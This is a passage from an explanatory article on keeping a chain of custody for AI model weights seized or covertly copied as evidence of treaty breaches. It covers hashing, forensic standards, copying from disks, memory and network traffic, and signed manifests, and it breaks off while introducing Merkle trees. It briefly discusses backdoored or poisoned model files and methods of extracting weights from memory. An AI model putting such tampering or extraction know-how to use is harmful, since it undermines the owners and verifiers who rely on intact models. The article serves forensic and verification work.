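# Chain of custody for seized or intercepted AI model weights

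## What has to be shown about a seized model file

A chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence, where, when and why, and what each holder did to it. Police keep such records so that a court can check that the knife, blood sample or hard disk in front of it is the one from the scene. A state needs the same kind of record when it obtains the weights of an AI model, the learned numbers that make the model work, and uses them to accuse another state of breaking an agreement. The accused state can reply that somebody altered, swapped or planted the file. Rival states rarely share a court that could settle the point, so the evidence has to withstand a check by a hostile expert.

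### Weights, files and hashes

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are programs that turn text or images into numbers, put those numbers through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and turn the result into text, images or actions. The weights are the numbers the network multiplies by. A developer starts with random values and adjusts them in small steps over an enormous number of examples. This process, called training, is the expensive part of making a model. With the right hardware and some software, anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without training it again.

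*On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* (Edwards, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual model file as a container for the architecture (the layers and how they connect) and the parameters, which are mostly weights. Developers can also save only part of this, and each software framework has its own formats, such as .pt or .pth for PyTorch and .tf or .h5 for TensorFlow. Developers normally split a large language model's weights over many files, and the model normally also needs a few small companion files to run, such as a configuration file and a table used to split text into numbered pieces. Evidence about a model therefore concerns a set of files, and losing one small companion file can make terabytes of weights hard to run.

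A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, written as 64 letters and digits. If two parties calculate the hash separately and get the same value, they hold the same file. If their files differ by a single bit, the two values look unrelated. Strictly speaking, different files with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible files than possible hashes, but nobody has published such a pair for SHA-256.

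A hash does not show who made a file, when they made it, or whose machine it was on. It also does not measure how much a file has changed. Some frameworks can export a model to another framework's format, and the exported file will have a completely different hash even if every weight has kept its value. So a hash mismatch proves that two files differ, but the models in them may still be the same.

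### Three ways to obtain the weights

Suppose two rival states have agreed to limit the models that either may train. One of them, the seizing party, obtains a model and believes that a developer in the other, the accused state, trained it in breach of the limit. The model has one trillion parameters at two bytes each, so its weights take up 2 TB and fit on a pocket-sized drive. In one version of this case, inspectors copy the weights in a data centre in the accused state, and in the other, an intelligence service copies them secretly.

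Several proposals for verifying AI agreements include inspection with consent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, and argue that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a phase of trial audits and inspections leading up to an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects nuclear plants. In its example of a limited inspection, inspectors check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. Inspectors with only that mandate would have no reason to copy a model, so the invented case assumes a broader one. Inspection with consent helps custody because the accused state's own staff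 are in the room and can calculate the hash at the same moment as the inspectors, but the inspectors depend on their hosts to lead them to the right server.

Weights can also turn up inside the seizing party's own jurisdiction, on servers a foreign developer rents or on a traveller's laptop. Police then take the machine under a warrant. Ordinary digital forensics developed for cases like this, and the physical machine helps a good deal because it has a serial number, user accounts, deleted files and an owner. But the accused state has no representative present and little reason to defer to a judge its rival appointed.

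Covert copying covers network intrusion, interception of traffic and help from an insider. Arms control has relied on intelligence for decades. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up agreements during the Cold War, and states verified the agreements they did reach in the early 1970s with satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, relies partly on its members' existing intelligence services for verification. It borrows a clause from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that "each Party shall use national technical means of verification", meaning satellites, signals collection and other remote sensing. It also cites American laws that gave defectors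 and former Soviet weapons scientists a way to settle in the United States. A defecting engineer is one obvious source of a copied model.

Rivalry between states creates the demand for such evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report that draws on 18 expert interviews, points out that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. But a secretly copied file is weaker evidence than a satellite photograph in one respect, because it is harder for others to check. A missile silo stays where it is, so other states with satellites can photograph it again, but nobody outside the seizing party can easily copy the same file from the same server, especially once the accusation is public.

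### Four replies open to the accused state

The accusation depends on four claims, any of which the accused state can deny: the file that the seizing party presents is identical to the file that was first hashed, the file that was first hashed is identical to the file at the moment of copying, the file was copied from the place that the seizing party names, and the published test results are what the presented file really produces. The "first hash" here is the earliest one that someone other than the seizing party can date, since a hash that only the seizing party vouches for is only as reliable as that party's word.

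Standard forensic procedure is best at answering the charge that somebody changed the file in custody. If an outsider holds the first hash, anyone with access to F₂ can recalculate its hash and compare the two. Only changes made between the copying and the first hash would go undetected. That gap may last no longer than the hash calculation if inspectors and hosts work side by side, but it may last months if an intelligence service copied the file in secret and its government is still deciding whether to reveal the copying.

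For that period, the accused state can claim that the seizing party altered or swapped the file. Edwards and colleagues list replacement, hidden backdoors and gradual poisoning among the ways a model can be tampered with, and note that the malicious part can lie in the parameters rather than in any readable instruction. The seizing party could take a harmless model from the accused state, train it a little further on dangerous material, and produce a file of the same size and format that behaves quite differently.

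An unaltered file may still have come from somewhere else, such as another country's laboratory, a public download or the seizing party's own data centre. Someone might have placed it on the developer's server shortly before the inspectors arrived. These possibilities are hard to rule out for model files. Analysts sometimes trace ordinary malicious software to its author by coding style, but a model file contains none of the code its programmers wrote, and Edwards and colleagues conclude that current methods can hardly tie such a file to an author without the source code.

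The accused state's last possible reply is to dispute the tests rather than the file. The seizing party will have run the model and reported, say, that it gives expert help with a forbidden weapon. The accused state can then exploit a real technical weakness in such tests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, explain that a model's behaviour can depend not only on its input but also on the random seed, the inference settings, the preprocessing of the input and any tools or documents connected to the model. Two honest laboratories can therefore get different results from the same 2 TB file. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that this variation can give wrongdoers plausible deniability, and it would do the same for a government.

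An accused state can give several of these replies at once, and it does not have to prove any of them if doubt is enough for its purposes. Iran, for instance, has dismissed intelligence documents about its nuclear programme as forgeries. A state may also protest that the copying was illegal. That complaint can matter a great deal in diplomacy, but it does not change the facts about the file, and it is in some tension with a claim that the file came from somewhere else.

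### Integrity and authenticity

Integrity means the file's bits have not changed since it was first hashed. Authenticity means the file is the model the seizing party says it is, and came from the developer and place that party names. Even a complete custody record and a matching hash establish only integrity.

Suppose the seizing party trains the model itself and gives a hash of it to a neutral embassy the next morning. From then on, two officers sign for every movement, the drives stay in a sealed safe, and five laboratories recalculate the hash and get the value that the embassy holds. The matching hashes would correctly show that the file has not changed since the embassy received the hash, but the accusation would still be false.

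The same point in terms of probability: let G be the hypothesis that the file is genuine, P the hypothesis that the seizing party planted it before the first hash, and R the flawless record from the first hash onwards. Bayes' rule gives

Pr(G | R) / Pr(P | R) = [Pr(R | G) / Pr(R | P)] × [Pr(G) / Pr(P)].

A careful forger keeps records as good as an honest investigator's, so Pr(R | G) and Pr(R | P) are about equal. The first factor on the right is then about 1, and reading the record barely changes the odds. Whether observers accept the file still depends on how much they already trusted the seizing party. The record is still worth having, because without it the accused state could claim that the file was tampered with later, as well as that it was planted.

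Proving authenticity requires evidence from outside the custody record. The best such evidence is a reference hash, which the developer or a third party recorded from the model before the seizure. If it matches the first hash, the seizing party has exactly the developer's file. Edwards and colleagues describe a routine that would produce such hashes: a company keeps an offline, read-only database of its production models' hashes and regularly checks the running models against it. The company in their setting is the victim and wants the comparison, but the company in the invented case is in the accused state. Opening its database would help convict its own government, so a reference hash is most useful when someone other than the company holds it.

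Authors use these terms differently. Edwards and colleagues use "authenticity" to mean that nobody has changed the data since collection, which is what "integrity" means here. Mixing the two senses of "authenticity" in a dossier could lead to claims that go far beyond what its hashes support.

### What ISO/IEC 27037 covers

The main international guidance on handling digital evidence is ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012). The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission issued it jointly. According to IsecT's guide to the standard, *ISO/IEC 27037* (2026), no globally accepted standard for acquiring such evidence existed before it. Police forces had their own national procedures, which caused problems when evidence from one country had to be presented in another's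 courts.

The standard divides the work into four processes, which carry over to the invented case fairly directly.

| Process | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Searching for potential evidence, recognising it and documenting it | Finding the servers that hold the weights and the companion files |
| Collection | Gathering the physical items that contain the evidence | Removing the drives or the whole server |
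| Acquisition | Creating a copy of data within a defined set | Copying the 2 TB and leaving the machine in place |
| Preservation | Safeguarding the integrity or original condition of the evidence | Storing the copy so that nobody can change it unnoticed |

Police with a warrant will often collect the hardware itself. Inspectors and intelligence services will mostly acquire only a copy of the file, so they lose any other evidence the hardware may have held about where the file came from. An intermediate option is to make a forensic image, which copies a whole storage medium bit for bit, including deleted data.

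The standard also sets four requirements for handling evidence. In the plain-language version given by the trade site Police1, auditability means documenting every action, method and tool so that an outsider can examine them, and justifiability means being able to explain and defend each choice. ISO defines repeatability as getting the same test results in the same environment, with the same computer and drive, and reproducibility as getting them in a different environment, with another computer or operator. Reproducibility matters more between rival states, because a result that appears only on the seizing party's machines will not persuade anyone who suspects that party.

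ISO defines spoliation as making or allowing changes to potential evidence that diminish its value. Tampering is deliberate spoliation. This distinction favours the accused state. Its ambassador will probably allege tampering, but its experts only need to demonstrate spoliation, for example by showing that a technician opened the weights in a program that saved them again in a slightly different form. Neither definition fits planting very well, because both describe changes to existing evidence, and a forger who builds a whole model and claims to have found it hasn't changed any existing evidence.

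The standard stops before analysis, so it gives no guidance on how to test a model. A related standard, ISO/IEC 27042, covers analysis and interpretation, including the records needed for independent scrutiny (IEC, 2015). The first standard leaves admissibility, weight and relevance to each jurisdiction. It names ordinary devices such as hard drives, floppy disks, mobile phones, navigation systems, cameras and networked computers. ISO calls this list indicative, and the standard's abbreviations include terms for networked storage, so it has some relevance to data centres. But it has no entry for models, and IsecT describes its scope as traditional computer systems, not cloud computing. Its example hash functions are MD5 and SHA1. Researchers have constructed different files with the same hash under each function, so a rival could reject either outright.

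The standard's dependence on national law is a deeper problem. ISO requires users to comply with national law and to adapt the procedures to the legal requirements of their jurisdiction, but a dispute between two states involves at least two jurisdictions and often has no judge. The standard gives the first steps to a "Digital Evidence First Responder", a person with the authority, training and qualifications to act at the scene. An inspector under a treaty qualifies. An intelligence officer who copies weights from a foreign server may have the training, but his authority comes from his own government, and he is probably breaking the law of the place where he acts. A note to the definition allows for responders who fall short on one of the three points, but it refers the matter to local law, organisational policy and individual circumstances, and local law would probably count against a covert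 operation.

The 2012 text is still current. The standards bodies confirmed it unchanged in 2018, and ISO's catalogue entry puts it at stage 90.60, the close of a review, dated December 2023, with no replacement draft listed (ISO, 2012). The British version, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 27037:2016* (2012), is labelled "Current, Under Review". The identical American adoption, ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 27037:2012 (R2024)* (2012), was last reaffirmed in 2024. According to ISO's abstract, a draft revision of the general forensic standard ISO 21043-2 still leaves the recovery of data from storage media to ISO/IEC 27037.

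### How far forensics has reached models

Investigators of AI systems have only begun to adapt these rules. Dehghantanha and Homayoun trace "AI forensics", meaning the investigation of AI systems, to a 2020 workshop paper by Baggili and Behzadan. Edwards and colleagues, including Baggili, narrowed the subject to model files and proposed a subfield called "AI model ballistics". A model examiner would match a model to its creator, as a firearms examiner matches a bullet to a gun.

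Edwards and colleagues use the example of a fictional hospital system that recommends surgery. It suddenly starts giving bad advice, and several patients die. The investigator has to consider whether someone replaced the model, someone poisoned it gradually, it was malicious from the start, or a software update broke it. That investigator can check system logs, ask who had access and compare hashes with the owner's records. A seizing party in the covert version of the invented case may have none of these sources. Edwards and colleagues also suggest registering models on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can quietly rewrite, but they do not expect wide adoption soon.

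By August 2026 the field had a more systematic outline. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the established forensic standards remain useful but do not describe weights, checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of a model) or training data in detail. They sort investigations by access. A white-box investigator has the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer produced the model. A grey-box investigator has the logs and settings of a deployed system, and a black-box investigator sees only inputs and outputs. The seizing party does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because it has the weights but perhaps not the training data or training records, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider often the most probative evidence of origin. They allow for such fragmentary access, but they place higher confidence in white-box findings on the assumption that the investigator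 has much more than the weights alone.

They are fairly reassuring about preserving weights, which are static. An investigator can hash and sign them, store them immutably and log every transfer, as with any other file. They worry about preserving logs, connected documents, an agent's memory, and services that a provider updates without notice, because all of these can change.

They call their workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard" and acknowledge that it has not yet been tested across a body of real investigations. Their own example, like the hospital system, is invented. In it, a financial adviser's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and the firm, the model's provider and a regulator each investigate. The provider shares its findings where it cooperates. The two draft AI standards listed near ISO/IEC 27037 in ISO's catalogue address other subjects,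 namely security threats to AI systems (ISO/IEC 27090) and privacy (ISO/IEC 27091).

The missing capability that Dehghantanha and Homayoun most want is what they call model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version and settings that produced it. They want it for regulators who have seen the behaviour but cannot get access to the model. A party that seizes a model has the model but cannot show which service, if any, ran on it. Attestation would help with that too, if it existed before the seizure and someone other than the accused developer could produce it.

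## Taking the copy from disks, running servers or network traffic

Acquisition starts with a list of what to copy, because the weights are of little use without their companion files. Inspectors can agree on the list with their hosts before they arrive, but an intelligence service often has to draw it up during the operation from directory names and file sizes.

### What belongs to the model

| Item | Contents | What it can later help to prove |
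|---|---|---|
| Weight shards | The learned numbers, split over many files | What the model can do, since every test depends on them |
| Configuration | Number and size of the layers, number format | That two laboratories built the same network from the shards |
| Tokenizer | The table that splits text into numbered pieces | That two laboratories gave the model the same input |
| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights that change how the main model behaves | Whether a behaviour comes from the main model or an add-on |
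| Serving code | The software and settings that load the model and answer requests | How the developer ran the model |
| Optimizer state | Running averages that the training software keeps for each weight | That somebody trained the model on this system |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Versions saved during training | How the weights developed, and so where they came from |
| Logs | Records of training, access and use | Who trained or ran the model, and when |

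Large files with similar names can hold different things. According to the list of frameworks that Edwards and colleagues compiled, Keras can save checkpoints, the optimizer state or the whole model, while PyTorch saves a "state dict", a set of named weights without the program that uses them. The file extension often does not show which of these a file contains, so the team has to find out and record it.

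Training software uses the optimizer state to decide how far to adjust each weight at the next step. Running the model doesn't require it, so a hurried team may fail to copy it. Developers normally omit it when they publish a model, so finding it beside the weights suggests that somebody trained the model there. However, brief extra training on a downloaded model would also produce an optimizer state.

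When the developer has changed the standard network design, the weights are hard to use without the serving code. In *Achieving Zen*, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026) recovered 21 models from the memory of running machines, 14 of them customised versions of seven public models. Thirteen of the 14 could not be converted to ONNX, a common exchange format, from the weights alone, because ONNX needs a definition of every non-standard layer and those definitions were in the code. Once the researchers had recovered the code as well, all 21 models performed almost exactly as they had before. Their tool, ZEN, rebuilds a customised model by patching its custom code into the nearest public model. A secret model might not closely resemble any public one, which gives the seizing party more reason to copy the code along with the weights.

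Dehghantanha and Homayoun's longer list includes the standing instructions given to a model, the documents it could look up and records of the tools it used. A team needs these if the accusation concerns what a deployed service did, but they are less important if the accusation is only that the developer trained a model above the agreed limit.

### Taking the device, imaging it or copying files

Taking the device preserves the most evidence, and an expert from the accused state can examine the same object later. This works for a laptop but less well for a data centre, where the storage system normally spreads each file over many drives, so a single drive may hold only fragments of the model. The cluster may also hold other customers' data, which would be taken too.

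Investigators who take a forensic image instead of the disk itself still get the disk's deleted files and unused areas, which can hold remains of earlier checkpoints or of a deleted download.

Examiners normally read a drive through a write blocker, a device or program that lets read commands through and stops write commands. Connecting a drive without one can change it, because an operating system may automatically update file times or repair its own records. A blocker on the cable cannot stop the controller inside a solid-state drive from clearing deleted blocks while the drive has power, so two accurate images of one drive may differ in the unused areas even if every file is the same. A blocker is also little use on a server that must keep running. The nearest substitute is a snapshot, a read-only view of the storage as it was at one instant.

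*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227; Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) is a short set of instructions for system administrators after a security incident. It advises making a bit-level copy of the system's media and then a second copy for analysis, so that nobody works on the evidence copy.

Selective copying takes only chosen files. It still counts as acquisition under ISO's definition, but somebody has to decide which files to include. The copy omits deleted files, unused space and the contents of neighbouring directories. It may also lose the original file times, because many copying programs give each new file the time of copying by default.

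This loss especially affects claims that the weights were planted. An image of the server might show months of checkpoints leading up to the weights, or a single transfer the night before the inspection, while a folder of selected files would show neither. If the accused state is innocent, it may therefore have its own reason to want an image, although it will also worry about what else the inspectors would see.

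Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, measured how much of this surrounding evidence ordinary computers keep. The experiments used three programs for running language models at home, Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, each on Windows 11 and on Ubuntu Linux. Murtuza imaged the disks before and after installation, gave each program the same ten prompts, shut the machines down and searched the images. The results differed sharply by program:

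- LM Studio had kept all ten prompts and all the answers, with times and the name of the model.
- Ollama had kept every prompt typed at its command line, but no answers, and its history did not include prompts that other software sent to it.
- llama.cpp kept no history of its own. The operating system's list of typed commands preserved prompts that were part of the launch command, and nothing from interactive sessions.

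The disks also held information about the models themselves. Ollama stores a list of SHA-256 hashes for the parts of each model. Files in GGUF, the format all three programs use, record the model's architecture, number of parameters and level of compression. LM Studio's folder names identify the publisher of a downloaded model even if the user renames the file, and some of these folders remain after the user deletes the weights. An examiner who copied only the weight file would miss these folders.

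These findings apply best to the traveller's laptop. Murtuza excluded servers and cloud systems, and assumed that the suspect was not a capable state actor and did not use full-disk encryption. If a government supported a developer in breaking an agreement, both assumptions would probably be wrong.

### How long the copying takes

The minimum copying time in seconds is eight times the number of bytes, divided by the speed of the connection in bits per second. The table below gives this time for a fast link inside a data centre (10 Gbit/s) and a slow covert channel (100 Mbit/s). Real copies take longer because the drives at both ends also limit the speed.

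| Data | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 1.9 days |
| One full training checkpoint | 14 TB | 3.1 hours | 13 days |
| Whole storage cluster | 10 PB | 93 days | 25 years |

The checkpoint is seven times the size of the weights because a common training set-up stores 14 bytes per parameter: two for the working weight, four for a more precise copy of it, and four for each of two running averages.

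Inspectors cannot image everything, because no host would let them occupy a storage cluster for three months and the contents would change long before they finished. They could instead copy an amount between 2 TB and 10 PB. The weights, one full checkpoint and the bare weights from five earlier points in training come to 26 TB, which takes just under six hours to copy at the higher speed. Alternatively, the team could image one server that runs the model, which would preserve the deleted files on that machine. This takes less than seven hours if the server has 30 TB of local drives.

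Brezinski and Killalea advise erring on the side of collecting too much. This is good advice for inspectors with a day on site, who can keep copying until the working day ends. A covert team may have to stop at 2 TB, because each further hour of copying increases the risk that somebody notices the traffic.

The team has to record how it chose what to take. The record should name the person who made the selection and state the rule they used, such as every file in a named directory, or every file above 1 GB changed in the past year. It should also list what the team saw but left behind, and why. Lack of time is an acceptable reason if the timings support it.

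A full directory listing would support this record while adding little data. If the 10 PB cluster held 100 million files, a listing of their names, sizes and dates at 200 bytes each would come to 20 GB. That would take 16 seconds to transfer at 10 Gbit/s, though the cluster would need longer to produce it. The accused state could then point to any file it considers relevant, and everyone would know whether it existed when the listing was made. Hosts may still refuse to provide a listing, because file names can reveal other projects.

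### Servers that are still running

A server loses the contents of its memory when the power goes off. RFC 3227 therefore sets out an "order of volatility" for collecting evidence, starting with whatever will vanish soonest. The processor's registers and cache come first, then main memory and the tables of running programs and network connections. Temporary files are next, followed by disks, logs held on other machines, the physical layout of the system and archive media.

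Dehghantanha and Homayoun have adapted the idea to AI systems, again from most to least volatile:

1. Memory on the accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic
2. The full text in front of the model during a request
3. Network traffic and calls to outside tools while in transit
4. The host computer's main memory
5. Logs of requests and answers
6. Document stores that the model can search
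7. Stored records of an agent's actions, and its saved memory
8. Weights and checkpoints
9. Training data and the records of how the developer produced the model

They recommend collecting the most volatile evidence within reach first, however valuable the durable evidence might be. This makes sense for inspectors who want to know what a server is doing at that moment, because switching it off to remove its drives may destroy the only proof that it was running the forbidden model.

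The rule fits the covert case badly. An intruder's access can end at any minute, and an intruder who spends the first hour on main memory may never reach the weights. The ranking also measures how quickly evidence disappears in normal operation. Weights are stable as long as their owner wants to keep them, but an owner who expects an inspection can delete 2 TB in seconds, or destroy the encryption key even faster. The seizing party should therefore consider how soon it could lose each item for any reason, and it could often lose the weights very soon.

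Copying from a running machine always changes it a little. The copying program overwrites whatever was in the memory it occupies, logging in creates a log entry, and reading a file may update its access time. Brezinski and Killalea warn against programs that change the access time of every file, such as tar, which many administrators would use first to pack up a directory of weight shards. They also warn that disconnecting a machine from the network can trigger a "deadman switch", a program that wipes the evidence when it detects that the machine is offline.

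They advise keeping these changes small and writing them down. The team should record the program it used and its version, the account it logged in with, each command and its time, and the difference between the server's clock and UTC, the international reference time. An automatic transcript can capture most of this, as long as it is saved to a separate drive. They also suggest noting who was present and how they reacted, since a record that the host's engineer watched the copying and raised no objection could be useful five years later.

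RFC 3227 also tells investigators not to trust the programs on the system, because an attacker may have replaced them. In an inspection, the concern is that the hosts could doctor the copy command to give inspectors a different file and report success. Investigators normally bring their own tools on read-only media, but a data centre's operators have good reasons not to run a rival government's software on their servers. The two sides could examine the tools together beforehand, or copy from a snapshot on a separate machine that neither controls alone. RFC 3227 acknowledges that even trusted tools can miss something if malicious software has altered the operating system.

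Record-keeping is harder for covert operators. Before they copied anything, they probably installed software, used somebody else's account and perhaps interfered with the logs. A full record of these changes would help outside experts judge the copy, but it would also show the accused state how the operators got in. Brezinski and Killalea expect investigators to be able to reproduce their methods exactly and have independent experts test them, which an intelligence service will rarely agree to. The service can at least write a full record on the day of the copying and keep it, since one written after the accused state has objected would be much less convincing.

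### Weights readable only in memory

Sometimes an investigator can read the weights only in memory. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues point out in *AI Psychiatry* (2024) that the stored model may be encrypted, or that the machine may load it over a network from another country. Ordinary hardware cannot run encrypted weights, so the software decrypts them first, and they stay readable in memory while the model runs.

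The weights are hard to find in the accelerator's memory because they are stored as long runs of numbers, with nothing to mark where one layer ends and the next begins. The researchers' tool, AiP, takes one image of main memory and one of the accelerator's memory. It searches main memory for the object that represents the whole model, then follows links from that object to a description of each layer's shape and the address of its weights. It can then use these descriptions to split the accelerator's memory into the right pieces and load them into a fresh copy of the framework.

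Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues tried this on five network designs under six framework versions. They recovered all 30 models, the largest with about 95 million parameters, and each matched the original's accuracy on test data. They also took ten pairs of images, five minutes apart, of each of two models still in training. Those recovered versions also matched the originals' accuracy.

ZEN, the 2026 follow-up, reached 8 billion parameters with Llama 3. The model in the invented case is 125 times larger. Its weights alone would fill 25 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each, whereas both studies used machines with a single graphics card. The same principle should apply, but an inspector would need images from several servers and a map of which layers were on which chip. The images can be taken some minutes apart if the model is only answering requests, because its weights do not change.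 During training, every step changes the weights, so the pieces may come from different steps.

Hardware protections can also prevent an investigator from reading the weights in memory. ZEN's developers assume that the hardware does not encrypt memory, and the earlier paper lists secure enclaves, which are protected regions of memory, as a limit on all such methods. An AI developer who expected spies would have good reason to use these protections.

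Loaded weights stay in accelerator memory much longer than the temporary values a model calculates during a request, which later requests soon overwrite. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mean those temporary values when they call recovery from accelerator memory "largely aspirational" with current tools, so they don't contradict the results above.

A serious weakness of a memory copy as evidence is that its bytes may differ from those of the file on the disk. Serving software often rearranges or compresses weights as it loads them, and some methods of reading memory introduce errors. *DeepFreeze* (2021) recovered a model from a small commercial device with a cold boot attack, which reads what is left in memory chips just after the power goes off, and the recovered weights contained errors. Equal accuracy, the main test in *AI Psychiatry*, is good evidence that two models behave alike, but it is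 far weaker than a matching hash. A seizing party that has only a memory copy should label it as one, keep the raw memory images and not expect the copy to match any reference hash.

### Copies taken from network traffic

Developers move weights between sites, for example from a training cluster to the data centres that serve customers. An intelligence service with access to the cable can record the transfer without accessing the servers at either end. The recording leaves no trace on the developer's servers, but the service has to reassemble the file from the packets it captured.

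At the usual packet size, a 2 TB file is split into about 1.4 billion packets. If the recording equipment misses one in a million, the copy has about 1,400 gaps and lacks 2 MB of data, or roughly a million weights. The sender will not resend the missing packets, because it repeats a packet only if the intended recipient fails to confirm it, and the recipient received everything. The missing data is lost unless the developer sends the file again.

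Losing a million weights out of a trillion might make little difference to how the model behaves, provided the analyst leaves a space of exactly the right length for each gap. Closing a gap moves every later number in that shard out of place and turns the rest of the shard to nonsense. Filling the gaps with zeros keeps the positions right but adds data that the developer never sent, so the record must show where the analyst added them. The hash of the repaired file will not match the developer's in any case.

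The analyst also has to make choices when reassembling the file. Fast transfer programs often send parts of a file over several connections at once, so the analyst has to work out where each part belongs. A repeated packet may overlap an earlier one, and reassembly programs differ in how they resolve the overlap. The service should keep the raw recording, which is only a few per cent larger than the file, and the exact version of the reassembly software, so that another laboratory can repeat the work from the packets.

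Encryption will usually prevent an eavesdropper from copying weights from network traffic. A careful developer encrypts transfers between sites, and an eavesdropper without the keys learns only the volume, the time and the two addresses. An intelligence service that has stolen the keys can read the contents, but it has trouble proving to anyone else that they are authentic. In TLS, the most common system for protecting web traffic, the server signs the opening exchange but not the data that follows. Both ends protect that data with shared secret keys, and anyone who holds these keys could produce a false recording that passes the same checks, as an accused state with expertise in cryptography will point out.

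An expert who doubts a copy taken from a disk can ask to see the original again, but network traffic no longer exists once it has arrived. The developer still has the file at one end or both but has little reason to hand it over, so supporting evidence has to come from other parties. Edwards and colleagues list internet providers and hosting companies among the places outside a network where investigators can find logs. If a carrier in a third country recorded a transfer of about 2 TB between the same two addresses at the same hour, its record would support the claim that such a transfer took place but would not show what was transferred.

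### How common failures show

If inspectors copy only some of the files and don't record how they chose them, the omissions usually come to light through files that refer to other files. A large model normally comes with an index that lists every shard, and a configuration file may name an adapter or a custom program. If the index lists 400 shards and the seizing party presents 398, an outside expert will find the gap in minutes. An omitted file that nothing else mentions, such as a filter that blocked dangerous requests before they reached the model, is harder to spot. The accused state can produce that file whenever it chooses and ask why the inspectors left it out. If the inspectors had recorded their selection rule and kept a directory listing, they could give a routine, truthful explanation.

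A technician who converts the weights to another format, often just to get them running, can leave several signs. The file header may name a program version released after the seizure. The file size may also change, since a trillion parameters take up 2 TB at two bytes each but only 1 TB at one byte each. Converting between bfloat16 and float16, two common number formats, leaves the size the same because both use two bytes per number, but bfloat16 covers a wider range and float16 is more precise. After a conversion from bfloat16 to float16, the last three bits of almost every weight are zero, because bfloat16 has three fewer bits of precision. An analyst who knows this can detect the conversion in seconds. Keeping the original file unchanged and converting only a working copy avoids the problem.

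Clocks are often wrong. ISO defines system time as the time generated by the system clock, which need not be correct. If a server's clock runs 12 minutes slow, its log can show the inspectors logging in before the visitors' book shows them entering the building. The accused state can present this mismatch as proof that somebody invented the log. A note made that day of the clock's difference from UTC explains the mismatch. If all the shards have modification times within the same 27 minutes, the copying program probably replaced the original times, in which case the team has lost its evidence of when the developer wrote the files.

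A copy can mix checkpoint versions if the developer saves a new version over the old one during copying. The early shards then come from one version and the later shards from another. This is an obvious danger on a slow covert channel, because a training run may save many checkpoints in the 1.9 days that the copy takes. Modification times that fall into two clusters reveal the mixture, as do different training step numbers in the companion files. The model's behaviour may not reveal it, because neighbouring checkpoints differ only slightly and the mixture can run almost normally. The developer never had the mixed model, so the accused state could truthfully deny having made it. Copying from a snapshot prevents the problem. Where that is impossible, the team can hash each shard as it copies it and read the source again at the end. Any shard whose hash has changed must be copied again.

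## Fixing the contents with hashes, signatures and timestamps

Hashes calculated during copying reveal errors between the source and the copy. To show five years later that its copy has not changed, the seizing party must also record the hashes in a manifest, a signed list of every file with its size and hash, and have an outside party timestamp it. It should do this quickly. The US Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) recommends in its position paper of September 2019 (version 1.0) that investigators calculate hashes as early as possible during collection.

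### The file list

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a manifest for commercial models in which each entry pairs a file's path with its hash. An evidence manifest also needs to record each file's size in bytes, its modification time on the source, the time of copying, and whether it is a direct copy or one that analysts reassembled from packets or memory. It should cover the companion files as well as the weight shards, since editing one line of the configuration can change the model's behaviour without altering any weights.

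Two clerks who list the same files must be able to produce the same manifest, byte for byte. They need a written rule for the order of the entries (alphabetical by path, for example), the text encoding and the hash function. Otherwise they could list the files in a different order and get different hashes for the whole manifest.

### Telling repackaging from a change of values

The parties can tell a change of file format, or a new division of the same weights into shards, from a real alteration if the manifest also contains hashes of the tensors. A tensor is a named block of numbers, such as the weights of one layer, with a number format and a shape (4,096 rows by 4,096 columns, for example). For tensor j, the clerk calculates

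v_j = H(format_j ‖ shape_j ‖ values_j)

t_j = H(name_j ‖ v_j)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining one piece of data to the next. The rule has to state how to write out the values, for instance row by row with the lowest byte first. It should also put the length of each piece in front of it, so that nobody can shift the boundary between two pieces and get the same hash from different contents. The clerk then sorts the m tensors by name and hashes the list:

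T = H(t_1 ‖ t_2 ‖ … ‖ t_m)

T does not depend on how the tensors are split across files. Keeping the v_j values as well makes it possible to match tensors that a framework has renamed, because renaming changes t_j but not v_j.

| File hashes | Tensor hashes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The files are identical |
| Different | Same | Somebody repackaged the model and kept every value |
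| Different | A few differ | Somebody changed certain layers, or one shard is damaged |
| Different | Nearly all differ | Another checkpoint, further training, or a different number format |

Tensor hashes can differ between copies of the same weights because one framework may store a matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, and another may merge three matrices into one. An analyst who knows the rearrangement can reverse it on a working copy and recalculate the hashes, but can't reverse compression that has discarded precision. Tensor hashes also depend on a program that interprets the file, so both sides must be able to read that program's source code. A plain file hash needs no interpretation, which is a good reason to calculate it first.

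### A tree over the chunks

A single hash of the whole 2 TB can show that two copies differ, but not where. A Merkle tree can locate the difference because it hashes the data in pieces and then combines the hashes in pairs.

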